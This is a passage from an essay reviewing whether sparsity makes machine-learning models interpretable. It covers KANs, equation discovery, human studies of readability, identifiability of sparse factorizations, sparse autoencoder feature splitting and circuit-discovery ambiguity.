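This last step again uses a fixed list of functions, now for one variable at a time. *A Glass-Box Deep-Learning Method for Electrical Energy System Modeling* (2024) notes that the size of this list strongly affects how much computation the conversion takes. The choice of function can also be ambiguous. The function 200(1 − cos(0.1x)) stays within 0.001 of x² for all x between −1 and 1, so data with noise of 0.01 would hardly distinguish them. But at x = 30, the first gives 398 and the second 900. In the demonstration,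 the user knows the formula is right because the error drops to the limit of the computer's precision, which would not happen with noisy data.

### Does the sparsest network have the right structure?

The simplicity rule can select a network with the wrong structure, as it did with the equation learner. Martius and Lampert trained many versions and chose among them by ranking both error and the number of active units. One target formula contained the product of x₂ and a cosine of x₁, which takes at least six units to write correctly. The selected network had five and approximated the product with a sine and a cosine whose arguments mixed the two inputs. It predicted well even at twice the training range, but its structure was wrong because no unit multiplied x₂ by anything.

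On another formula, nine of ten runs got stuck on an approximation, even though the correct structure was sparser. When Martius and Lampert removed cosine from the available units, the network found the correct formula every time, so in this case the larger set of units had made the search worse.

Sahoo and colleagues later used 40 measurements from outside the training range to help choose between models. Giving any weight to sparsity then made the choice worse, so they used sparsity only in training. They still recovered their most complicated hand-written formula in only about half the runs. They suspect that the number of units is a poor measure of simplicity. A few well-chosen measurements under new conditions may be more useful than a stronger preference for small networks.

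The final network also depends on the starting weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, which works like addition on a clock with 59 hours. Randomly changing the starting weights by around one millionth produced a quite different final network. The networks kept a similar tree-like shape, so their general structure was more stable than their individual connections. A description of one trained network may therefore be of little help in predicting which connections the next one will use.

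Networks from different training runs can agree with each other and still use the wrong variable. In *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling aluminum electrolysis dynamics* (2022), Lundby, Rasheed and colleagues trained 100 networks with an L1 penalty to predict how a simulated aluminium cell changes. On average they could remove 93% of the weights, and many of the networks ended up with the same connections. The simulator's equation for the mass of the frozen ledge along the side of the cell includes the ledge's temperature. Only 22 networks used that temperature, while all 100 used the temperature of the wall, which isn't in the equation but closely follows the ledge temperature.

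The most common network for that quantity, found in 63 of the 100 runs, had one neuron in each hidden layer. It was easy to read, but it modeled a nonlinear process as effectively linear. For a similar output, Lundby and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may have been too strong. A reader who trusted the network because so many runs agreed would have learned the wrong cause and missed the nonlinearity.

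Sparsity helped these networks predict. Over long forecasts, the dense networks were much more likely to make very large errors. With 200,000 training examples and short forecasts, lightly penalised networks had about half the error of dense ones, while the most heavily penalised had about seven times as much. So the penalty that gives the simplest diagram can be far from the one that gives the best model.

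### How KANs compare with ordinary networks

The first comparisons favoured KANs, but several used formulas that Liu, Wang and colleagues had chosen because they knew a compact KAN could represent them. The comparisons were also based on the number of parameters, even though evaluating a spline takes much more arithmetic than multiplying by a weight. In an example from *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 arithmetic operations, while an ordinary network with 25 parameters needs 36.

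*KAN or MLP* (2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks, controlling for both the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic. With equal parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight formulas from the original KAN paper. With equal arithmetic, the two were roughly level, with KANs better on two formulas and worse on one. Ordinary networks did better on two standard sets of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *seqKAN* (2025) concludes that KANs are a viable alternative only when they can do the job with considerably fewer and narrower layers. It is plausible that they can for short scientific formulas, but much less so for recognising images.

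None of this tests whether KANs are easier to understand, and better accuracy would not show that they are. For readability, it matters more whether training can find a small KAN when nobody knows the right size beforehand. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried this on one of the Jacobian elliptic functions, which take two inputs, and found a network with two hidden nodes and a typical error of 0.007. Their most accurate network had seven hidden nodes in four layers and an error of 0.0001. Both approximate the same function, so the structure a reader sees depends on how much error the user accepts.

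*Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) starts with oversized networks and uses training to choose which edges to switch off. Removing edges was "necessary but not sufficient". The method produced compact and accurate models only when training also chose how many layers to use and trained intermediate layers to make their own predictions. The number of steps in a composition seems to need separate control, because a network with few connections can still spread a simple calculation over too many layers.

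The most direct test at a larger scale is *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves, 2026), which replaced the MLP layers of a six-layer language model with KAN layers. The model has about 10 million parameters, tiny by current standards, but its KAN layers contain 884,736 learned curves. Alves could reconstruct and rank all of them. Only 0.4% were inactive, and 87.8% were clearly nonlinear. Removing the least active 20–25% hardly affected the model's predictions, but pruning an ordinary network by a comparable amount also had little effect. Across ten random seeds, the KAN versions had no consistent advantage over strong ordinary networks on tests of grammar and world knowledge.

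Seven curves are enough for the distance formula, so a person can inspect each one. Inspecting every curve in Alves's model, at one minute each, would take about 20 months without a break, and the person would still have to work out how the curves combine.

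## Is a short formula or a small model thereby understood?

A person can look over all seven terms of the Lorenz equations, or all seven curves of a small KAN, in a few minutes. In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Conor Rowan and Alireza Doostan argue that this isn't enough to make a model interpretable, and that researchers who extract equations from data have confused sparsity with interpretability. Their case rests mostly on thought experiments. Other researchers have tested what people can do with small models, and found that sparsity helped with some tasks but not others.

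### Sparsity, transparency and mechanism

Rowan and Doostan reviewed 16 papers on discovering equations and found that few define interpretability. In practice, researchers use the word in three senses:

- sparsity: the formula is compact and uses familiar functions
- transparency: a reader can tell from the formula how it behaves over a wide range of inputs
- mechanism: a reader knows what the formula means physically

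All 16 papers rely on sparsity, eight also appeal to transparency, and only two appeal to mechanism.

Suppose someone pushes on the free end of a beam, records the displacement u for each force F, and gets this law from sparse regression, with both constants positive:

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam's stiffening as it bends further. The predicted displacement peaks at F = λ₁/(2λ₂) and falls to zero at twice that force. The engineer knows that pushing harder won't straighten the beam, so they wouldn't trust the formula at forces that large.

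Now let F be hours of study and u an exam score relative to the average. The formula is as easy to read as before and peaks in the same place, but its two terms no longer correspond to any known mechanism. A reader can't tell whether the fall after the peak reflects exhaustion or is just what happens when you fit a parabola.

Another invented example describes the concentration c of a substance along a line:

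∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² + λ₃c − λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c

The first three terms on the right represent flow, diffusion and a chemical reaction. If λ₄ is positive, the fourth removes the substance fastest where the concentration is high and changes steeply. We can describe this effect exactly, but we know of no process that produces it.

Rowan and Doostan contrast this with a published formula that a sparse neural network found for the energy Ψ stored in an elastic material:

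Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 log[(1 + exp(−1.356I₂))^1.314 (1 + exp(0.755I₁))^0.515 (1 + exp(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J))^1.874 + 1] − 6.686

Here J is the change in volume, and I₁ and I₂ are standard measures of deformation. The formula is ugly, but its role is clear. It relates deformation to stored energy, and the theory of elastic materials requires some function that does this.

Based on these examples, Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model that scientists can derive. The energy formula qualifies in the second way, and Rowan and Doostan say it would still qualify if it were a dense network.

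Their definition is far from structural interpretability. The force network inside Desai and Strachan's model meets the definition because we know what the network is for, even though we can't tell how it works.

The energy formula is also more readable than it looks. If we write s(x) for log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU, it becomes

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 s(1.314 s(−1.356I₂) + 0.515 s(0.755I₁) + 1.874 s(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J)) − 6.686

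In this form, one inner unit depends only on I₂, another only on I₁, and a third on all three inputs. Since s is an increasing function and the weights outside it are positive, Ψ rises with I₁ and falls with I₂ when the other inputs stay fixed. Writing the formula in steps makes some of its behaviour clear, although Rowan and Doostan say that nobody can interpret its mathematical form by inspection.

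Their historical example is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which papers on equation discovery often cite as a model of what they hope to achieve. Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates a planet's orbital period T to the size of its orbit a:

T² = ka³

Kepler did not know why this held. Newton explained it about 70 years later. For a circular orbit, gravity must supply the force that keeps the planet on its circle, so GMm/a² = 4π²ma/T², where M is the sun's mass, m the planet's mass and G the gravitational constant. Rearranging gives T² = (4π²/GM)a³. This derivation shows two things that Kepler's short formula does not. The constant k depends on the sun's mass and not on the planet's, and Jupiter's moons obey the same law with a different k because they orbit a body with a different mass.

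### Does the definition ask too much?

Rowan and Doostan still think sparsity is useful, because a short equation is easier to derive from more basic principles. Suppose nobody had heard of flow or diffusion, and a dense network and a two-term equation both predicted c well. Neither would be interpretable yet, but someone might later derive the two-term equation from conservation of mass, while there is little hope of deriving the network's formula. Newton could likewise derive Kepler's laws because they were short. Rowan and Doostan doubt that sparsity helps in this way with empirical relations such as the energy formula, which engineers don't usually try to derive.

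One way to satisfy the definition is to limit the candidate terms to those with known physical meanings. Every term in the resulting equation then represents a known mechanism, but the equation can't include a new one. A term's presence also doesn't prove that its mechanism operates in the system, because the term could have been included by mistake, as the cubic terms were in SINDy's equations for the flow past a cylinder.

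The most awkward consequence of this definition is that nobody can interpret a new fundamental law, because scientists can't derive it from anything deeper. Rowan and Doostan accept this and conclude that revolutionary discoveries are not interpretable. Newton's law of gravitation would then have explained Kepler's laws without being interpretable itself. Christiaan Huygens did find gravitational attraction absurd, but physicists could still state the law, calculate with it and work out its implications for cases nobody had observed. That is also a kind of understanding, and the definition leaves it out. The definition is a better account of when a model explains the world than of when people understand the model.

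### Networks trained on language and images

A network that recognises dogs or finishes sentences cannot be derived from physical principles. Rowan and Doostan limit their definition to the physical sciences, and note that people elsewhere in machine learning accept explanations such as "it has two pointy ears and fur".

Part of the argument also applies to sparse networks. People already have the concept of pointy ears when they examine a network, just as the engineer already has the concept of elastic bending when reading a formula. If a network computes something for which people have no concept, making its connections sparse won't give them one, and they won't be able to interpret the unit, as with the fourth term in the transport equation.

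The argument from Kepler is weaker when the thing we want to understand is the network itself. Kepler's formula described the planets' motion without giving its cause. A network's weights and connections are the mechanism that produces its output, so someone who traces them correctly has found the cause of that output, even if they can't explain why training produced that arrangement. Sparsity can therefore help us understand a network more than it helped Kepler understand the solar system.

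But concept labels are less reliable than physical terms such as "diffusion", which refers to a definite mathematical expression. "Pointy ears" has no such definition, so a unit can match the label on some images and not on others. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) measured how often such labels are right in concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a list of named concepts and then classify it from a weighted sum of those scores. The images showed 200 species of birds, with human annotations for 312 attributes such as wing colour.

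A model can be sparse, fairly accurate and fully labelled even when most of its labels are wrong. One model used only about 8 of the 312 concepts per image and identified 69% of the birds, but the annotations supported only 17.5% of the concepts it used. Its concept scores came from a general image-and-text model that was not trained on the annotations. Another model, whose concept scores came from training on the annotations, used about 11 concepts per image and identified 77.5% of the birds, and 54% of its concepts were right.

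Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge, from the active concepts alone, whether a model had classified each of 30 images correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with the share of its concepts that were right (0.94), and much less with sparsity. Trust isn't the same as understanding, but people seemed to care more about whether the concepts were right than how few there were.

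### Running a whole model and understanding its parts

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be decomposable but far too large to simulate, so Lipton argues that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large linear model. Decomposability can also be fragile, since the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

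Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people run small models by hand. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and tiny neural networks. All had between two and five inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. For the regressions and networks, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. They then had to say what the model would answer if one input changed slightly, without redoing the worksheet. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried:

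| Model | Got the output right | Got the output right after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

With the neural networks, people did better than the 50% expected from guessing when they could follow the worksheet, but not detectably better on the second question. They could carry out the calculation without learning much about how the network behaves. Some took more than 30 minutes. People took longer when a model of any type had more operations, but Slack and colleagues saw a clear drop in accuracy only for decision trees, perhaps because the other models covered a narrower range of sizes.

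People who search for formulas also tend to judge readability by size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data, as aiming for simulatability. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) assesses interpretability by counting a formula's nodes (its variables, constants and operations). *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that formulas with more than roughly 10 or 20 nodes may be hard to read.

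Size turns out to be a poor guide. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people to questions about random formulas. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs, and others asked, for example, whether the formula could be negative over some range. For each kind of formula, they multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted the resulting percentage:

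score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n₁ the number of operations, n₂ the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines, and n₃ the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points. Putting a cosine inside a sine lowers it by 8.6, about as much as adding nine or ten variables. The fit explains only about half the variation in scores, but the difference between the two reductions is large.

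Composition is therefore hard to follow if people have to read it as bare algebra. The nested formula for x² from Liu, Gan and Tegmark's network is the kind of formula that Virgolin and colleagues found to be hard. Naming the intermediate quantities might help, as it did with the squared distance I.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how the length and form of a list of rules affect how well people can use it. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take too long over any one question. Participants used the rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. Each extra rule added about one second to their response time, and each new intermediate concept added about six. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately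 than when it was spelled out wherever a rule used it. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy.

These results don't show that named intermediate steps are bad in general, because the concepts were arbitrary combinations of conditions and each named one appeared only twice. Readers already know what a squared distance is, and a large model might reuse it hundreds of times. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster, which fits Rowan and Doostan's point about prior knowledge.

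*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a small study that is closer to the problem of reading a KAN. Its 25 participants read plots of how single inputs affect a prediction, with different curves for different conditions, and answered 83% of the warm-up questions correctly. The models in the study add their curves together, but a KAN feeds the output of one curve into the next, which may be much harder to follow.

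### Does a readable model help people catch its mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. All the models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the experimenters presented the models.

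People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But on typical apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last apartments in the test were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it by adding more than a million dollars for the bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but warning people that an apartment was unusual essentially removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the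 apartment.

A readable model may help people who audit it more than people who use it, so I wouldn't take this result as evidence that transparency is useless for finding faults. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the coefficients that the model would misprice it. They had time and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

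Having few inputs doesn't help with every task either. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate and found no evidence that the number of features made a difference.

### Sparse final layers

In most image classifiers, the last step is a weighted sum of learned features for each possible class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and made only this last step sparse, using an L1 penalty and a penalty on squared weights. A standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 2,048 features available for each class. They cut this to between 20 and 30, and accuracy fell only from 74% to 72%.

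Keeping only the ten largest weights for each class reduced accuracy to 58% with the dense layer and 70% with the sparse one. Removing those ten and keeping the rest reduced it to 55% with the dense layer and 11% with the sparse one. A list of each class's ten most heavily weighted features is therefore close to a full account of the sparse layer's decisions, but it leaves out much of what determines the dense layer's.

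To test whether people could use the features, Wong and colleagues showed them pictures representing five features for a class, along with the features' weights but not the name of the class. People then chose which of three photographs the model would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, while guessing would be right 33% of the time. The result is strong because the photographs were not used to make the pictures.

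The sparse layer also exposed a fault in a language model that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments without bias against religious and other groups. Words for such groups made up 43% of the words associated with the features that counted against toxicity, which suggested that adding one of them would make a comment seem less toxic. In three examples, adding "christianity" to a toxic comment lowered its score from just above 0.5, the cutoff for toxicity, to between 0.45 and 0.49. The changes are small and the scores were already close to the cutoff, but they match the prediction made from reading the layer.

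*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with an even sparser last step, in which 0.24% of the weights are nonzero. Fewer features may be more pleasant to read. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. But participants predicted the model's output about equally well with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, at 63–65% accuracy.

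As in Wu's galaxy network, the layers that compute the features stay dense. To read the last step, people must also be able to recognise the features. Wong and colleagues say that pictures of the features in standard image networks are often hard to interpret, so they mainly show features from networks trained to resist deliberate tampering.

Features from language models can be even harder to understand. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 32 people tried to tell whether short pieces of text came from early or late in a model's training, some with hints based on features from a sparse autoencoder. Most of these hints improved accuracy, but several features were too subtle for people to distinguish in the time they had.

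## Can sparsity single out one set of features and connections?

A correct reading of a sparse network doesn't rule out another, equally sparse network that computes the same function from different features. It therefore doesn't show that the next network trained on the task will work the same way, or that a structure extracted from a dense network is the one that network uses. Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), in *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization*, argue that interpreting a sparse model requires its parameters to be stable or identifiable. Parameters are identifiable if only one set of parameters fits, apart from changes that make no real difference.

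### Six ways to build one small matrix

Suppose a network has two layers with no nonlinear step between them, so that y = ABx. Its hidden features are h = Bx. For any invertible matrix R,

AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B)

so a second network with features R⁻¹h gives exactly the same outputs. Some choices of R only reorder the features, or double one feature and halve the weights that read it. These changes are harmless, and a preference for zeros can't rule them out because they leave the number of zeros the same. Other choices of R mix the features, which usually fills in the zeros.

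Take the outputs y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which correspond to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Any two hidden features can produce them, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. A typical pair needs all eight weights. But there are four special features, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and each one in the pair saves a weight. Two of them together need only six, which is the minimum with two hidden features. We can choose two features out of four in six ways, so there is a six-way tie:

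| Hidden features h₁, h₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Nonzero weights (first + second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | 2 + 4 |
| x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | 4 + 2 |
| x₁ + x₂, x₂ | h₁ | h₁ − 2h₂ | 3 + 3 |
| x₁ + x₂, x₁ | h₁ | 2h₂ − h₁ | 3 + 3 |
| x₁ − x₂, x₂ | h₁ + 2h₂ | h₁ | 3 + 3 |
| x₁ − x₂, x₁ | 2h₂ − h₁ | h₁ | 3 + 3 |

The first row is the matrix times the identity, and the second is the identity times the matrix. After rescaling h₂, the third row is a lower-triangular matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) times an upper-triangular matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, −2).

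Counting zeros therefore narrows infinitely many networks to six but doesn't distinguish between them. L1 doesn't single one out either, because when we rescale each feature to make the sum of absolute weights as small as possible, the first two networks tie at about 5.7 and the other four at about 6.8.

We can tell the six networks apart by ablation, but not by testing their inputs and outputs. If we set h₂ to zero, the first network outputs x₁ twice, the second outputs x₁ + x₂ and 0, and the third outputs x₁ + x₂ twice. So there is a right answer about which features a given network uses.

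A nonlinear step between the layers removes much of this freedom, because mixing features before the step has a different effect from mixing them afterwards. With a ReLU, the only choices of R that always work are those that reorder features or multiply them by positive numbers. Ties can still occur, however. Suppose the hidden units square their inputs, as in the toy network at the start, and the target is x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². We can complete the square in two ways:

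- (x₁ + ½x₂)² + ¾x₂²
- (½x₁ + x₂)² + ¾x₁²

Each version uses two hidden units and five connections, the minimum. One has a unit that depends only on x₂, and the other has one that depends only on x₁.

### When the pattern of zeros is known

The six networks in the table all have different patterns of zeros, so knowing which connections are missing would leave only one network, up to the scale of its features. *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2021), by the same three researchers, gives a general condition under which the pattern of zeros is enough for two linear layers. Each hidden unit links certain inputs to certain outputs. If no two units link the same input to the same output, and every unit has a nonzero weight on each side, the product of the two layers determines all the weights up to scale.

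For example, before squaring, the four units of the toy network at the start compute x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and three versions of that sum with two signs reversed. We can compute all four sums in two steps, starting with x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, x₃ + x₄ and x₃ − x₄. Each of these four features links two inputs to two sums, so it determines a block of four entries in the 4 × 4 table of overall weights, and the blocks don't overlap. Each entry in a block is the feature's weight on one input times its weight in one sum, so we can recover both sets of weights from the block, except for a scale factor.

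Zheng and colleagues extend this to many layers with what they call butterfly patterns, in which each layer has at most two nonzero weights per row and per column. They prove that the factors are unique up to scale if no row or column between layers is entirely zero. Their algorithm splits the matrix into two factors, then splits those factors, and so on. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, it replaces about a million weights with ten layers of at most 2,048 weights each.

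The theorem assumes that we know the pattern, that the matrix is an exact product of such layers, and that there are no nonlinear steps between them. The pattern matters for the toy network's sums because we could instead begin by pairing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, or x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃. All three pairings need 16 weights, but each gives different intermediate features. Even a known pattern doesn't help if it allows every weight to be nonzero.

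Tomaso Poggio and colleagues study functions built from steps that each take only a few inputs, a property they call compositional sparsity. They proved that deep networks can approximate such functions efficiently. For a general function of eight inputs with one bounded derivative, cutting the error to a tenth can take 100 million times as many units. If the function combines its inputs two at a time, their upper bound on the number of units needed rises only 100-fold. Related results limit how badly networks with few inputs per unit can generalise from their training data. These theorems help to explain why a sparse structure might exist and why a network might learn the function from a reasonable amount of data, but they don't single out one structure, because all three pairings are compositionally sparse.

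### Recovering features from activations

Activation sparsity can provide more information than a count of weights, because different inputs activate different features. Suppose a network stores three features as three directions in space, and exactly two are active on each input. The activations then lie on three planes, one for each pair of features. Any two planes meet in a line along the direction of the feature they share. We can therefore find all three directions without knowing any of them beforehand.

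But this works only if the features occur in enough different combinations. If the second and third never occur together, we see only two planes. The line where they meet still gives the first feature, but the second and third could each point in any other direction within their own planes.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem of this kind by Hillar and Sommer in a larger argument about trained networks. It starts from a result by Reizinger and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the best possible classifier recovers the hidden variables behind its data up to a linear transformation. The network then has the right features, but mixed by an unknown R. Sparse coding should undo the mixing, except for the features' order and scale.

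When the dictionary is known, the activations are enough to recover the features with high probability if the number of neurons is greater than a constant times K log(N/K), where N is the number of possible features and K is the number active at once. With a million possible features and 100 active at once, K log(N/K) is about 920. The coherence bound for fixed lists also assumes a known dictionary, but it covers every sufficiently sparse combination of features instead of most of them.

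A trained model may not meet the conditions for this argument:

- The first theorem assumes that training has found the best possible solution and that the network has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. A network in superposition has fewer, so, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the two steps don't quite fit together.
- Both steps treat activations as sums of features. Some variables, such as the orientation of an object, may need a curved arrangement instead. A plain sum also can't distinguish a blue triangle and a red square from a blue square and a red triangle.
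- Sparse autoencoders look for the active features with a single weighted sum and a ReLU. Even when the sparse features are recoverable in principle, this encoder is too simple to recover them optimally. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this might be why different models don't always yield the same features.

Sparsity can also help to identify hidden causes outside a network. Klindt and colleagues cite theorems by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues, and by Yujia Zheng and Kun Zhang, that rely on sparse relationships, for example when each hidden cause affects only some of the observations. Suppose two independent causes, s₁ and s₂, follow the same bell curve and produce three observations: s₁, s₁ + s₂ and s₂. Independence alone isn't enough to identify the causes, because any rotation of the pair gives another independent pair. But the original pair needs only four connections to the observations,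 while a rotated pair needs five or six, unless the rotation just swaps the causes or flips their signs.

Sparsity alone isn't enough here either. We could take s₁ and s₁ + s₂ as the causes and get the third observation by subtraction, again with four connections. These two causes are not independent, so we need both assumptions, sparsity and independence, to exclude them. But the features inside a network are often far from independent. If a network has one feature for dogs and another for labradors, the labrador feature should be active only when the dog feature is.

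### When the sparsest dictionary splits a concept

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this kind of hierarchy creates a problem for sparse dictionaries. Suppose a network stores "dog" and "labrador" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. Most dogs activate only the first direction, while labradors activate both. A dictionary containing these two directions needs two active entries to represent a labrador, with an L1 norm of 2.

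We can replace the labrador entry with one that points halfway between the two directions. A labrador then activates only this entry, at about 1.41, and other dogs still activate only "dog". The new dictionary reconstructs everything just as well and is sparser by both L0 and L1, so a method that rewards sparsity will favor it. But it misrepresents how the network stores the concepts, because its "dog" entry no longer responds to labradors, while the network's own "dog" feature does.

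Dorrell proves a more general version for the standard objective, which combines squared reconstruction error with an L1 penalty. An optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that turns on only while another is active, unless the two point in the same direction. Instead, the dictionary has to split the broader concept into separate cases. Researchers have seen this splitting in sparse autoencoders. In one case, a feature for words starting with S failed to respond to "short", which had its own feature.

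Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries split features more finely. If the dictionary's size is unlimited, one optimal solution gives every datapoint its own entry. So when a sparse autoencoder has separate features for geometry and topology but none for mathematics, this is only weak evidence that the network lacks a general concept of mathematics, because the method would tend to produce that result even if the network had one.

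Dorrell tested the condition on a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. None of the roughly 14 million feature pairs violated the condition on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same dictionary of features to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code, and became more common on layers farther from the original. For example, a feature that responded to stray spaces in ordinary prose responded to indentation in code, including everywhere that another feature for nested code was active. The dictionary therefore depends partly on the data used to train it. The theory's conditions are necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient, and they don't account for the restrictions that a real autoencoder's encoder adds.

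### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed and tested every possible circuit in toy models. They found that several circuits, with different interpretations, could meet the usual criteria at once, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same effect in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D and some other tokens, the model sees A B C again and should predict D. They ran a standard circuit-finding method, which removes the connections that matter least, on tokens from four frequency bands and on a mixed sample. They ran each condition three times per model, which gave 75 circuits.

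The models seemed to use the same mechanisms for rare and common tokens, even though the circuits for them looked different and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only in one frequency band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also suggested that the models processed them in the same way.

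A method that missed real differences could have produced the same result, so the researchers tested it on six small networks trained on a different task. Each network had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations had already shown that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the method detected the difference. This makes the main result more convincing. However, the circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, so they can't reveal differences at a finer scale.

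*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that the different circuits it obtained for one task in one model also behaved differently, with almost no agreement beyond chance. It obtained them by varying the analyst's choices, such as the ablation method, the measure of success and the size cutoff. The circuits were still more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42. Both studies could be right, because they changed different things. Changing the frequency of the tokens may not affect the mechanism, but changing the definition of success may lead the method to a different one. So when two circuit diagrams differ, the mechanisms may or may not differ.

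Some of the disagreement comes from sampling. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) calculated the importance of connections exactly for two tasks in GPT-2 small and found that it varied from input to input. Circuit-finding methods average such scores over a limited set of inputs to choose which connections to keep, so a small change in the average can add or remove a connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

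They also found that many circuit tests keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including connections that the method had removed. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Someone who treats the selected connections as the explanation could therefore be relying on a test of a much larger circuit.

### Looking for the smallest circuit

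Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always remove the ambiguity, because there can be more than one. Suppose two neurons both output 1, and the next layer gives the right answer whenever their sum is above 0.5. Either neuron alone is enough, so there are two smallest circuits with nothing in common. Removing one neuron at a time would make it look as if neither matters.

Finding a smallest circuit is also difficult. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study whether any method can avoid searching through so many subsets in MLPs. One version of the problem asks for a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input. They find that many such problems are NP-hard, including some on shallow networks.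 Many remain hard even if we accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest, or a method that occasionally fails.

These are worst-case results, so a method could still work well on the networks that training produces, and a network trained to be sparse might be easier to search. But they mean that when a practical method returns a small circuit, we usually can't assume it is the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems whose solutions may be useful enough. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to that circuit. A simple way is to switch neurons off one at a time until the behaviour fails, then restore the last one. The remaining circuit works, and removing that neuron breaks it. This takes at most one test per neuron. However, the circuit may contain many other neurons that it doesn't need, and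 switching neurons off in a different order may lead to a different circuit.

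## Why do sparse features alone not reveal how a network computes?

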